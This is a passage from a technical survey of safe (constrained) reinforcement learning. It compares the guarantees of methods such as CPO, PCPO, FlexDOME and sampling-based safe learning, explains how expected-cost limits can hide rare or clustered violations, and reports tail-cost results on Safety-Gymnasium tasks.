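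In practice, CPO solves a simplified version of this problem, in which reward and cost are linear in the parameters. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the cost as it does in the Lagrangian method. It then shortens the proposed step until estimates from the data satisfy the constraints. Approximation errors can still leave the current policy so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

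If CPO solved the original problem exactly at an update, with some policy in the trust region meeting the predicted limit, the next policy would satisfy

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The number ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage, which is how much the new policy's actions in a state change the expected cost.

Take δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and, for illustration, ε = 0.1. Then √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is

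0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out no policy, whatever the limit. To reduce the excess to 1 with the same ε, the designer would need a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would make almost no progress. The bound is more informative over short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the excess is about 1.3 and the maximum total cost is 10.

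Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that provably never breaks the limit if training starts from a feasible policy, but its steps are too small to be useful when γ is close to 1. CPO gives up that guarantee for larger steps. The evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments in which simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. In one task the Lagrangian method worked well until about the 350th update, when a four-legged robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the method could raise λ. Starting with a very high λ prevented violations by a simpler robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

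Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' later Safety Gym tests. CPO's additional theory did not lead to better control of the cost there, which is less surprising given how little its bound rules out.

In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) present PCPO, an algorithm that first updates the policy to improve reward without regard to cost, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the predicted limit. From a feasible policy, its worst-case bound is the same as CPO's. From a policy already over the limit, the bound has an extra term that grows with the violation, so larger violations weaken the guarantee. Across four tasks, Yang and colleagues report less than a third of the constraint violation of earlier methods and about 15% more reward.

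### Regret and total violation

Learning theorists ask a different question: how much reward does the agent lose, and how far does it exceed the limit, over the whole of its training? Suppose the agent runs policy π_t in episode t, for T episodes. Its regret is the reward it lost compared with the best feasible policy π*, and its total violation is the excess over the limit:

Regret = Σ_t [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t)]

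Violation = Σ_t [J_c(π_t) − d]

A typical theorem bounds both by a constant times √T. After 10,000 episodes, √T is 100, or 0.01 per episode. After a million, it is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. The constant usually grows with the number of states and actions, so most of these theorems cover small problems where the agent can keep separate estimates for each state.

In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) prove √T bounds of this kind even for an agent that doesn't know the limit. Their example is a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws and has to infer the limit from noisy observations. They show that a cautious estimate of the limit reduces violations but also lowers reward. But like most earlier results, theirs uses the plain sum above, in which negative terms offset positive ones.

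### How violations cancel

Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route on odd-numbered trips and the long route on even-numbered trips. On odd trips, its policy has an expected cost of 0.02, which is 0.01 above the limit, and earns 2 more than the best feasible policy. On even trips, its policy has an expected cost 0.01 below the limit and earns 2 less than the best feasible policy. After any even number of trips, regret and total violation are both zero, although the expected cost exceeded the limit on half of the trips.

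Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue that such a guarantee provides little assurance of safety during learning. It lets episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it, but driving too carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one. They add that this cancellation is not just an artifact of loose analysis, because primal-dual algorithms do oscillate above and below the limit.

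The alternative is to count only the positive terms:

Strong violation = Σ_t max(0, J_c(π_t) − d)

Strong regret does the same for lost reward. Over 10,000 trips, the alternating robot has a strong violation of 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, so the problem is visible under the new measure.

Under strong violation, a cautious policy cannot offset a dangerous one, but a cautious action can still offset a dangerous action within the same policy. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every trip has a strong violation of zero, because each of its policies has an expected cost of exactly 0.01. Over 10,000 trips, both robots should still have about 100 collisions. The measure matters most when the limit is meaningful for each episode separately. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches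 may do irreversible harm.

Costs can also cancel between steps of the same episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the expected cost at each step, though its learner may still exceed these limits while it explores.

### The average policy and the last one

Cancellation also affects which policy the operator can safely deploy. If p and λ circle the solution, the average of p over a full circle is 1/2, so the policies meet the limit on average. Many convergence theorems concern this average. To achieve it in deployment, the operator would have to store every policy from training and choose one at random at the start of each trip. Averaging the networks' parameters instead would in general give a policy with a different cost.

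Practitioners usually deploy the last policy, or one of the last. If training oscillates, that policy's expected cost may be well above or well below the limit, depending on when training stopped. "Last-iterate convergence" means that the policies themselves approach the optimum.

Müller and colleagues obtain it by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty for large values of λ. The robot's best p then falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping at λ = 200, and the circles become inward spirals. The extra terms also shift the solution slightly, so they have to be small, but smaller terms make the spirals shrink more slowly.

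Their algorithm was the first efficient primal-dual method with a proof that strong regret and strong violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, T. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had earlier achieved √T bounds for both in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, but that Lagrangian method needed more computation and a known strictly safe policy. The newer algorithm doesn't need such a policy, but its bounds grow much faster, at T^0.93. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^0.93 is about 380,000. A later method reduced the exponent to 6/7, which gives about 139,000.

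Zuo and colleagues reduced the strong violation much further. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, trains against a limit stricter than the real one and relaxes it as the agent learns. This safety margin shrinks more slowly than the errors it must cover, so few violations occur after an initial phase. Apart from logarithmic factors, total strong violation then does not grow with the length of training. Strong regret grows as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 over a million episodes, because the agent gives up reward while the margin is larger than necessary. The last policy also converges, and with suitable settings it eventually meets the limit exactly.

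The constant can be enormous, however, because the proof allows the worst possible violation throughout an initial phase whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five-step episodes, for which that factor alone is nearly two million. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. With the smaller margin, FlexDOME still kept violations near zero where two earlier algorithms oscillated, but the theorem does not cover this version.

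Most of these results assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, even when the agent doesn't know one. FlexDOME, for example, takes the size of the margin as an input. Recent work may be starting to relax this assumption. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) studies a simpler problem in which each episode is a single decision, such as which controller to switch on. Its bound on strong violation does not depend on the margin, but its bound on regret still grows as the margin shrinks.

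### Starting from a policy known to be safe

An agent that knows a strictly feasible policy can stay within the cost limit throughout training by mixing that policy with ones it is unsure about. Suppose the operator knows that the long route is safe, but only knows that the collision probability on the short route is at most 0.05. If the robot takes the short route with probability 0.2, its overall collision probability is at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which meets the limit. Without the long route, it would have no policy known to be feasible to start with. As evidence accumulates and the upper bound falls towards 0.02, the robot can raise the probability of taking the short route towards 1/2.

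The robot still has to collide to learn how likely collisions are. To estimate a collision probability of 0.02 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, it needs about 750 trips on the short route, which would result in about 15 collisions on average. A theorist would correctly describe this as learning with zero constraint violation, because the constraint limits expected cost and does not rule out individual collisions.

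*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to problems with many steps and rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, using a baseline policy to keep every episode feasible. The size of the baseline's margin determines how much the agent can experiment.

A margin also helps when only the final policy has to be feasible. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares two targets for a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount κ and fall short of the best return by the same amount, learning takes about SAH³/κ² episodes, no more than without a constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, learning takes about SAH⁵/(κ²ξ²) episodes, where ξ is the margin of strict feasibility, so halving ξ quadruples this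 number. An operator who can set the limit slightly below the true requirement may therefore need fewer episodes by accepting a small excess over the stricter limit.

### A guarantee for every policy run during learning

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to continuous states and actions, as in robotics. The agent starts with a rough model of how the system moves and a bound on the model's error. It draws many random versions of the system consistent with both, and only runs policies whose predicted cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. New data narrow the range of possible systems, so the agent can gradually try policies with higher reward. It must also keep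 choosing policies that are informative enough, until none of the safe ones are.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2α for a chosen α, every policy run during learning and the final policy all satisfy J_c ≤ d. With α = 0.01, the designer can be 98% confident that no policy in the training run breaks the limit. This guarantee is much stronger than a bound on total violation or CPO's allowance of 140.

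It also needs strong assumptions. Random disturbances must be normally distributed, the bound on the initial model's error must be correct, and the designer must know enough at the start to identify a policy that meets the limit with a margin under every system the model allows. The number of versions required can also be impractically large. With four state variables, an error bound of 2 and α = 0.01, the formula gives a minimum of 13,700 versions. With 45 state variables, the minimum is more than 10³⁹.

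Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice. In simulated tasks of swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, their agent stayed within the limit throughout training, while an agent that relied only on its average prediction exceeded it. Starting from recorded drives, they also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round an obstacle, with a cost equal to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. The guarantee did not apply to the car, because its observations had 45 dimensions and it used a set of neural networks instead of the model in the theorem.

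Even where the guarantee applies, it limits only each policy's expected cost. The 98% is the confidence that these averages are acceptable, not the probability that a given trip is free of collisions. Vignola and colleagues name constraints on individual states as future work.

### The guarantees compared

The table lists what the proofs cover. Every entry concerns expected cost. "Strict feasibility" means that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, whether or not the agent knows that policy.

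| Method | What the proof guarantees | When it applies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method (Paternain and colleagues) | The dual value D(λ) comes close to the best feasible return; individual policies may break the limit | In the limit | Strict feasibility; near-optimal learning at every price; a network that can approximate any policy |
| PID Lagrangian (Stooke and colleagues) | Nothing proved for neural-network policies; fewer violations in experiments | – | – |
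| CSPO (Belouadah and colleagues) | Training approaches a point that nearly meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum | In the limit | Strict feasibility; smooth reward and cost |
| CPO (Achiam and colleagues) | J_c ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)² | Each update | Exact solution of the update; some policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit |
| PCPO (Yang and colleagues) | The same bound from a feasible policy, a looser one from an infeasible policy | Each update | Exact solution of both steps |
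| Primal-dual learning with an unknown limit (Zuo and He) | Total violation grows at most as √T, with cancellation | On average over episodes | Finite states and actions; strict feasibility |
| Regularised primal-dual learning (Müller and colleagues) | Strong violation grows at most as T^0.93 | On average over episodes, without cancellation | Finite states and actions; strict feasibility |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | Strong violation stays nearly constant; the last policy eventually meets the limit | Over all episodes, and for the last policy | Finite states and actions; strict feasibility with a known margin |
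| Sampling-based safe learning (Vignola and colleagues) | J_c ≤ d with probability at least 1 − 2α for the whole run | Every policy run, including the last | Correct bound on model error; bell-curve noise; a starting policy known to be safe with a margin |

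## How an average limit can hold while individual runs violate it

A limit on expected cost allows high costs in some situations if low costs in others offset them. The high costs can occur in a few bad episodes, in rare but severe accidents, in particular conditions such as fog, or late in an episode.

### A few bad episodes among many good ones

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is

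(90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10

The customary limit in Safety-Gymnasium is 25, so this policy is feasible with a mean cost well below the limit, although one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. More extreme policies are feasible too. In the benchmark's running tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and each step above a speed threshold costs 1. A robot that speeds at every step of one episode in forty, and never in the others, has a mean cost of 1,000/40 = 25.

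A Lagrangian method does not discourage this, because it adjusts the multiplier using only J_c − d. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same effect on the multiplier as the policy with ten bad episodes. If the uneven policy earns slightly more reward, the algorithm will select it.

A policy can meet an average limit while exceeding it in nearly every episode. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost of 24.96, which meets a limit of 25. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* that even the optimal policy of a CMDP may violate the constraint in each execution. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because if every episode exceeded the limit, the average would too.

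If a violation means a single unsafe step rather than a total above the limit, every episode can contain one while the average limit still holds. For example, if each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode exactly meets a limit of 25. For this reason, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain consider expected-cost limits often unsuitable for safety-critical applications such as driving, where one collision is unacceptable (*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

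### Frequent slight harm and rare severe harm

Suppose the delivery robot's cost measures how badly it hurts people, with 1 for a bruise and 100 for a broken hip. One version of the robot bruises someone on 1% of trips. Another never bruises anyone but breaks someone's hip on 0.01% of trips. Their expected costs are

0.01 × 1 = 0.01

0.0001 × 100 = 0.01

Both meet the operator's limit of 0.01, so the constraint doesn't favor either. That is fine if a hundred bruises are as bad as one broken hip, but the designer had to decide this when assigning the costs. With a separate cost, the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries make up for a collision, but still has to decide how many small injuries make up for a large one.

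The problem is worse if every contact has a cost of 1, however hard it is. The robot that breaks hips then has an expected cost of 0.0001 and looks a hundred times safer than the one that causes bruises. Giving each grade of injury its own cost and limit would help, but each limit would still apply only on average.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey the safety of systems that plan with a learned model of their environment. They point out that a planner can satisfy a limit on expected cost while permitting a few severe violations. They treat this as a fault in the criterion for choosing plans, separate from any error in the model's predictions; a planner that knew every probability exactly would make the same choice.

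Rare severe harm is also difficult to detect in tests. Testers can only estimate expected cost, by averaging over a finite number of episodes, as Vignola and colleagues note about their own experiments. In 1,000 test trips, the first robot causes about ten bruises, so its measured average is near 0.01. The second robot's measured average cannot match its true value in a test of this length. It has a 90% chance of completing every trip without an accident, for an average of zero, and a single accident raises the average to at least 0.1, ten times the limit.

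### Fog

Suppose now that the robot delivers in all weathers and cannot collide on clear days, which are 90% of the total. On the other 10% there is fog, and the probability of a collision is 0.1 per trip. With the same number of trips every day, the average is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The policy meets the average limit, but on a foggy morning the operator knows that the risk on each trip that day is ten times that limit.

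The rarer a condition is, the more risk the limit permits in it. If a fraction q of trips take place in fog and all others are safe, a limit of d allows a collision probability of d/q in fog. With d = 0.01 and fog on 1% of trips, d/q is 1, so a robot that hits someone on every foggy trip still meets the limit. Training can push a policy in this direction because, if clear days are safe and slowing down in fog would reduce deliveries, the policy with the highest reward takes all the permitted risk in fog.

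*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a fatal flaw of expectation-based constraints. Any starting state may be unsafe as long as the average is acceptable, and the average doesn't show which states are unsafe. The paper's example is an emergency stop by a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle, it will crash whatever the policy does, but from 60 metres it can avoid a crash. An average over starting positions doesn't distinguish crashes that no policy could have prevented from those that a better policy would have prevented.

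The car also shows why a designer cannot simply require safety from every state. Ma and colleagues require the limit to hold from every starting state where some policy can meet it, one of several constraints stricter than an average. They add that limits on the worst fraction of episodes don't guarantee this, because that fraction is taken over all starting states together. If fog is rare enough, foggy trips may be only a small part of the worst 10%.

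*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the use of a single multiplier, which combines the risks of all states into one global constraint. That constraint does not guarantee the safety of any specific state. For the robot, a unit of risk has the same weight in fog as in sunshine.

A limit on an average over circumstances can also make a policy too cautious. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example that *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through in detail. A system's expected share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5%. With probability 1/2, the system enters a region it can never leave, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the controller does. Otherwise, the controller chooses between two options.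 One earns $10 per step. The other earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time.

The controller has to take the $10 option. Although the $20 option's 10% is below the limit, choosing it would make the average over both branches (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, which is too high. Chong and colleagues calculate that the effective limit at the point of choice is 5%, because the other branch's 20% counts toward the average. The controller must therefore be more careful because of a bad outcome it already knows it has avoided. Runs that did enter the bad region permanently exceed the limit by 60%.

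Chong and colleagues show that, conversely, the limit can be unreasonably loose in states the system seldom reaches, as it is for the robot in rare fog. They conclude that constraints should apply only to what the decision-maker can control. Haviv's remedy was to constrain each run instead of the expectation.

Over a long enough run, variations in cost average out if the run keeps passing through all conditions, as when a robot works through many foggy and clear days. They don't in Haviv's example, because the system never leaves the region it first enters. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit on the expected long-run average with a requirement that the run's own average meet the limit with probability 1. The two are equivalent for certain classes of problem, but for many others they permit different policies.

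### Late violations and bunched ones

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, so about 150 of them weigh as much as one at the start. A system that runs indefinitely could be safe for its first 500 steps and unsafe at every step after that, and its discounted cost would be only

0.0066 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.66

It would satisfy a limit of 1 while being permanently unsafe from step 500 onwards.

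*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) recommends discounting because it can stop the learning algorithm from oscillating. Since costs are nonnegative, the discounted risk is never larger than the undiscounted risk, so a policy can meet a limit on the discounted risk while breaking the same limit on the undiscounted risk. The paper therefore suggests that an algorithm could estimate both, learning from the discounted risk and checking the limit against the undiscounted one.

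Tetteh and Fleming point out that the algorithms they tested on Safety-Gymnasium discount future costs in training but are evaluated on undiscounted totals. A robot that is unsafe on 2.5% of steps throughout a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted total of 25 but a discounted total of about 2.5. Mistakenly applying the limit of 25 to the discounted total would permit a robot to be unsafe on a quarter of its steps.

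A plain sum gives every step the same weight, but it does not reflect how violations are spaced. A motor that overheats for one second on 25 separate occasions may come to no harm, while 25 seconds of overheating in a row could burn it out, yet both count as 25. Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can stay within an expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, which matters in driving because a single unsafe manoeuvre can cause a crash.

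### What the average does guarantee

An expected-cost limit does restrict how often very costly episodes occur, provided that costs cannot be negative. Let C be the realised cost of an episode. Episodes that cost at least k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the average, and the others cannot subtract anything from it. Therefore

P(C ≥ k) ≤ J_c / k ≤ d / k

If a policy meets an expected-cost limit of 25 and costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality a run costs 250 or more with probability at most 25/250 = 0.1, and 1,000 or more with probability at most 0.025. For a cost of 25 or more, the bound is 1, so the inequality doesn't limit how often runs reach or exceed 25.

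This bound is the best possible without further information about the costs. Tetteh and Fleming's policy has a mean cost of 10, so the inequality caps the probability of a cost of 100 or more at 0.1, and the policy has such a cost in exactly 10% of episodes. The same reasoning caps the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at ten times the limit. Measurements of trained policies show that this average does exceed the limit.

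A designer can use the inequality to choose the limit. For example, a limit of 1 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes cost 100 or more. This may be much stricter than necessary, since it would exclude a policy that costs exactly 25 every time and so never comes near 100. The guarantee also disappears if the designer gives negative costs as credit for safe behaviour, because credit from many uneventful episodes could then offset an accident of any size.

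### Counting violations and asking whether any occurred

Many safety requirements concern whether a violation happens at all. Suppose each unsafe step has an undiscounted cost of 1, and let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The expected cost is then E[N], but the operator may care more about P(N ≥ 1), the probability of at least one unsafe step.

Wachi and colleagues relate the two through the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

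P(N ≥ 1) ≤ P(step 1 is unsafe) + P(step 2 is unsafe) + … = E[N]

If the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.01, at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step. An ordinary CMDP with a low enough limit can therefore cap the probability of a violation. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one unsafe step in 100,000. The customary limit of 25 allows one in 40, which is 2,500 times as many.

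Once the limit is 1 or more, the union bound is useless, because no probability exceeds 1 anyway. What an expected count means for the probability of a violation then depends entirely on how long violations last:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × (average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any)

Suppose a robot sometimes drives through a hazardous area and takes 50 steps to cross it, at most once per episode. A limit of 25 permits such an incident in 25/50 = half of all episodes. Other durations give very different answers for the same expected cost:

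| Unsafe steps in each affected episode | Share of episodes affected when the expected count is 25 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

A policy can also reduce its expected count without preventing any incidents. If the robot learns to cross the hazardous area in 5 steps instead of 50, its cost falls by 90%. This reduces the harm if it comes from exposure, as with heat or radiation, but not if it happens on entry, as when the robot drives off a kerb.

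Setting the count limit low enough for the union bound to work excludes some policies that are safe enough. A policy with a 50-step incident in 1% of episodes satisfies a 1% cap on the probability of a violation, but its expected count is 0.5, fifty times the limit of 0.01 that the union bound requires. Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by limiting the count instead of the probability. If the agent can represent any policy, the loss is at most about λδ, where δ is the permitted probability of a violation and λ is the multiplier for the limit on the average share of unsafe steps. The loss is therefore small when safety is easy to achieve. When both limits are zero, the two requirements are equivalent, because a nonnegative count with an average of zero is zero with probability 1.

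They also agree when an episode can contain at most one violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a model in which the system incurs a cost of 1 on reaching an unsafe state and then stops permanently. N is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a violation. The same is true of the delivery robot's collisions if a collision ends the trip. In other problems, a designer can assign a cost to only the first unsafe step, as long as the state records whether one has already occurred.

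For this kind of cost, the discounted cost equals the probability of a violation before the episode ends, if the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. With γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, and only 0.66% of episodes reach step 500. A discounted limit of 0.01 is therefore a reasonable way to cap the probability of an accident at 1% for a system that runs for about 100 steps.

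For a system that runs much longer, discounting can make expected cost a poor guide to the probability of a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a discounted form of the union bound. A violation at the last step, T, is weighted by γ^T, so the probability of any violation can be as much as γ^−T times the discounted cost. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 23,000. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%, the discounted limit would have to be 0.00000043. With γ = 0.999, the factor is only 2.7 and a limit of 0.0037 is enough. Mestres and colleagues still used discounting in their experiments because they found it worked better in practice.

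### From one trip to a fleet

The operator's limit of 0.01 collisions per trip allows a 1% chance of a collision on each trip, if a trip can have at most one. The probability that 100 independent trips all pass without a collision is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The chance of at least one collision is thus 63%. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of having none is about 0.004%. The operator would need a limit of about 0.0001 per trip to have a 99% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision. With that limit, the chance of completing 10,000 trips without one would again be 37%.

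The average is, however, quite informative about the fleet's total. If the expected cost is exactly 0.01 collisions per trip, 10,000 independent trips would produce between 80 and 120 collisions about 95% of the time. An insurer could use this to set a premium.

The forecast depends on the trips being independent, but fog affects every robot in a city at once. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips a day, with no risk on clear days and a collision probability of 0.1 per trip on the 10% of days with fog. It averages one collision a day, the same as a fleet whose trips each have an independent collision probability of 0.01. The fleet affected by fog has no collisions on 90% of days, compared with 37% for the independent fleet, but it has about ten on a foggy day.

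## How violations are distributed in trained policies

When a policy's mean cost per episode is limited to 25, the worst tenth of its episodes can still average up to 250. Most published results on Safety-Gymnasium give only the mean cost, so they don't show how close trained policies come to this. To measure the tail, Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. They averaged the cost of the ten highest-cost episodes and called a policy tail-safe if this average was within the limit.

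### The worst tenth of episodes

Three of the algorithms are Lagrangian methods built on the general-purpose learning algorithms SAC, TRPO and PPO. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, limit the size of each policy update. All five ran on PointGoal1, a goal-reaching task with hazards. Only some ran on the more cluttered PointGoal2 and on PointButton1, a button-pressing task.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
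|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
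| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In all of these results, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, though the highest figure comes from a single training run.

Of the nine results, only CPO on PointGoal1 met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. The other eight exceeded it on average too, so they mainly show that training failed to enforce the constraint it was given. Tetteh and Fleming treat the two cases as separate failures.

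The TRPO-Lagrangian robot routinely exceeds the limit, while the CPO robot is usually well within it and occasionally far over. CPO's worst tenth of episodes contributes 0.1 × 139 = 13.9 to its mean of 19, so its other episodes average about 6. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian's worst tenth contributes 11 to its mean of 47, and its other episodes average 40. CPO has the worse tail, although its mean is lower by a factor of 2.5.

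A later experiment in the same study produced more extreme cases. On PointPush1, a box-pushing task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 but averaged 76 over the worst tenth of episodes. An algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming developed had a mean of 20 and averaged 204 over its worst tenth. For both, the worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly all the cost. Both policies met the limit on average cost but earned almost no reward.

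### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next tested whether stricter constraints could fix the tail on PointGoal1. They tried four families of methods:

- Feasibility gating trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The agent pursues reward where the network predicts safety and otherwise tries to reduce the predicted violation.
- Budget-in-state methods let the agent observe how much of its cost allowance remains, and replace its reward with a penalty once the allowance runs out.
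- A tail-driven Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier according to the worst of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, instead of the mean alone.
- The fourth family predicts a whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalises the upper end of it.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the families that use a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above the limit. The last two families also failed on PointButton1, where return stayed near zero and the average cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

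Each of the 38 training runs used a different configuration and a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run). One failed run is therefore weak evidence about its method, but the agreement across so many configurations is harder to attribute to chance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalising them also penalises the task, but they don't claim to have isolated the cause.

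### Running robots

The results were much better on four running tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, explores optimistically and penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs. It was tail-safe on every seed in three of the tasks and on four of five seeds in the fourth. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned a reward of 2,868 with zero cost. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255, but with a mean cost of 308 and wide variation between seeds.

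Constraining only the average cost can also keep the tail safe. When Tetteh and Fleming changed OQ-SAC to penalise only the average predicted cost, it remained tail-safe on both bodies they tested. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its reward was also higher than the original version's, at 1,246 against 877. Training an ordinary Lagrangian method to a lower average limit sometimes worked too. SAC-Lagrangian brought the worst tenth below 25 with a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and a limit of 5 on Hopper, though each result comes from one seed. A policy that actually met an average limit of 2.5, a tenth of the usual one, would always be tail-safe. In navigation, however, the tested methods found no policy that was both this cautious and useful.

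Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a method can control the tail without losing return only if episodes that are both safe and productive are common. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all 200 further episodes on HalfCheetah, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return. The explanation seems plausible because a runner can hold its speed just below the threshold in every episode, whereas a navigating robot meets a new layout each time and may find hazards between itself and the goal.

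This may restate the results rather than explain them. The tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. To separate these possibilities, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the average cost in the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and that average reached 397. But no setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard, and the experiment used one seed.

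The run with two hazards didn't fit the trend. It stayed within the limit in 94% of episodes, yet the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes was 116. The six episodes over the limit must therefore have averaged at least 177. The share of episodes within the limit is more informative than the mean cost, but it doesn't show how far the other episodes exceed the limit.

Most of the main results use three seeds, and each tail estimate uses ten episodes. Each run also trained for only about a million steps. Longer training might bring the means, and perhaps the tails, closer to the limit.

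### Unsafe steps in a row

The policies with almost no return had surprisingly high-cost episodes, even though a robot that isn't pursuing its task might be expected to avoid hazards. These robots may be getting stuck. A robot that stops inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1 at every step until the episode ends, while one that is heading for a goal soon leaves.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure of how long unsafe behavior continues without a break. For each training episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They take the largest value in each batch of episodes and average these values across batches, usually keeping only the worst tenth. EMCC is 0.5 if the longest unsafe runs last half an episode.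 They calculate it separately for each third of training.

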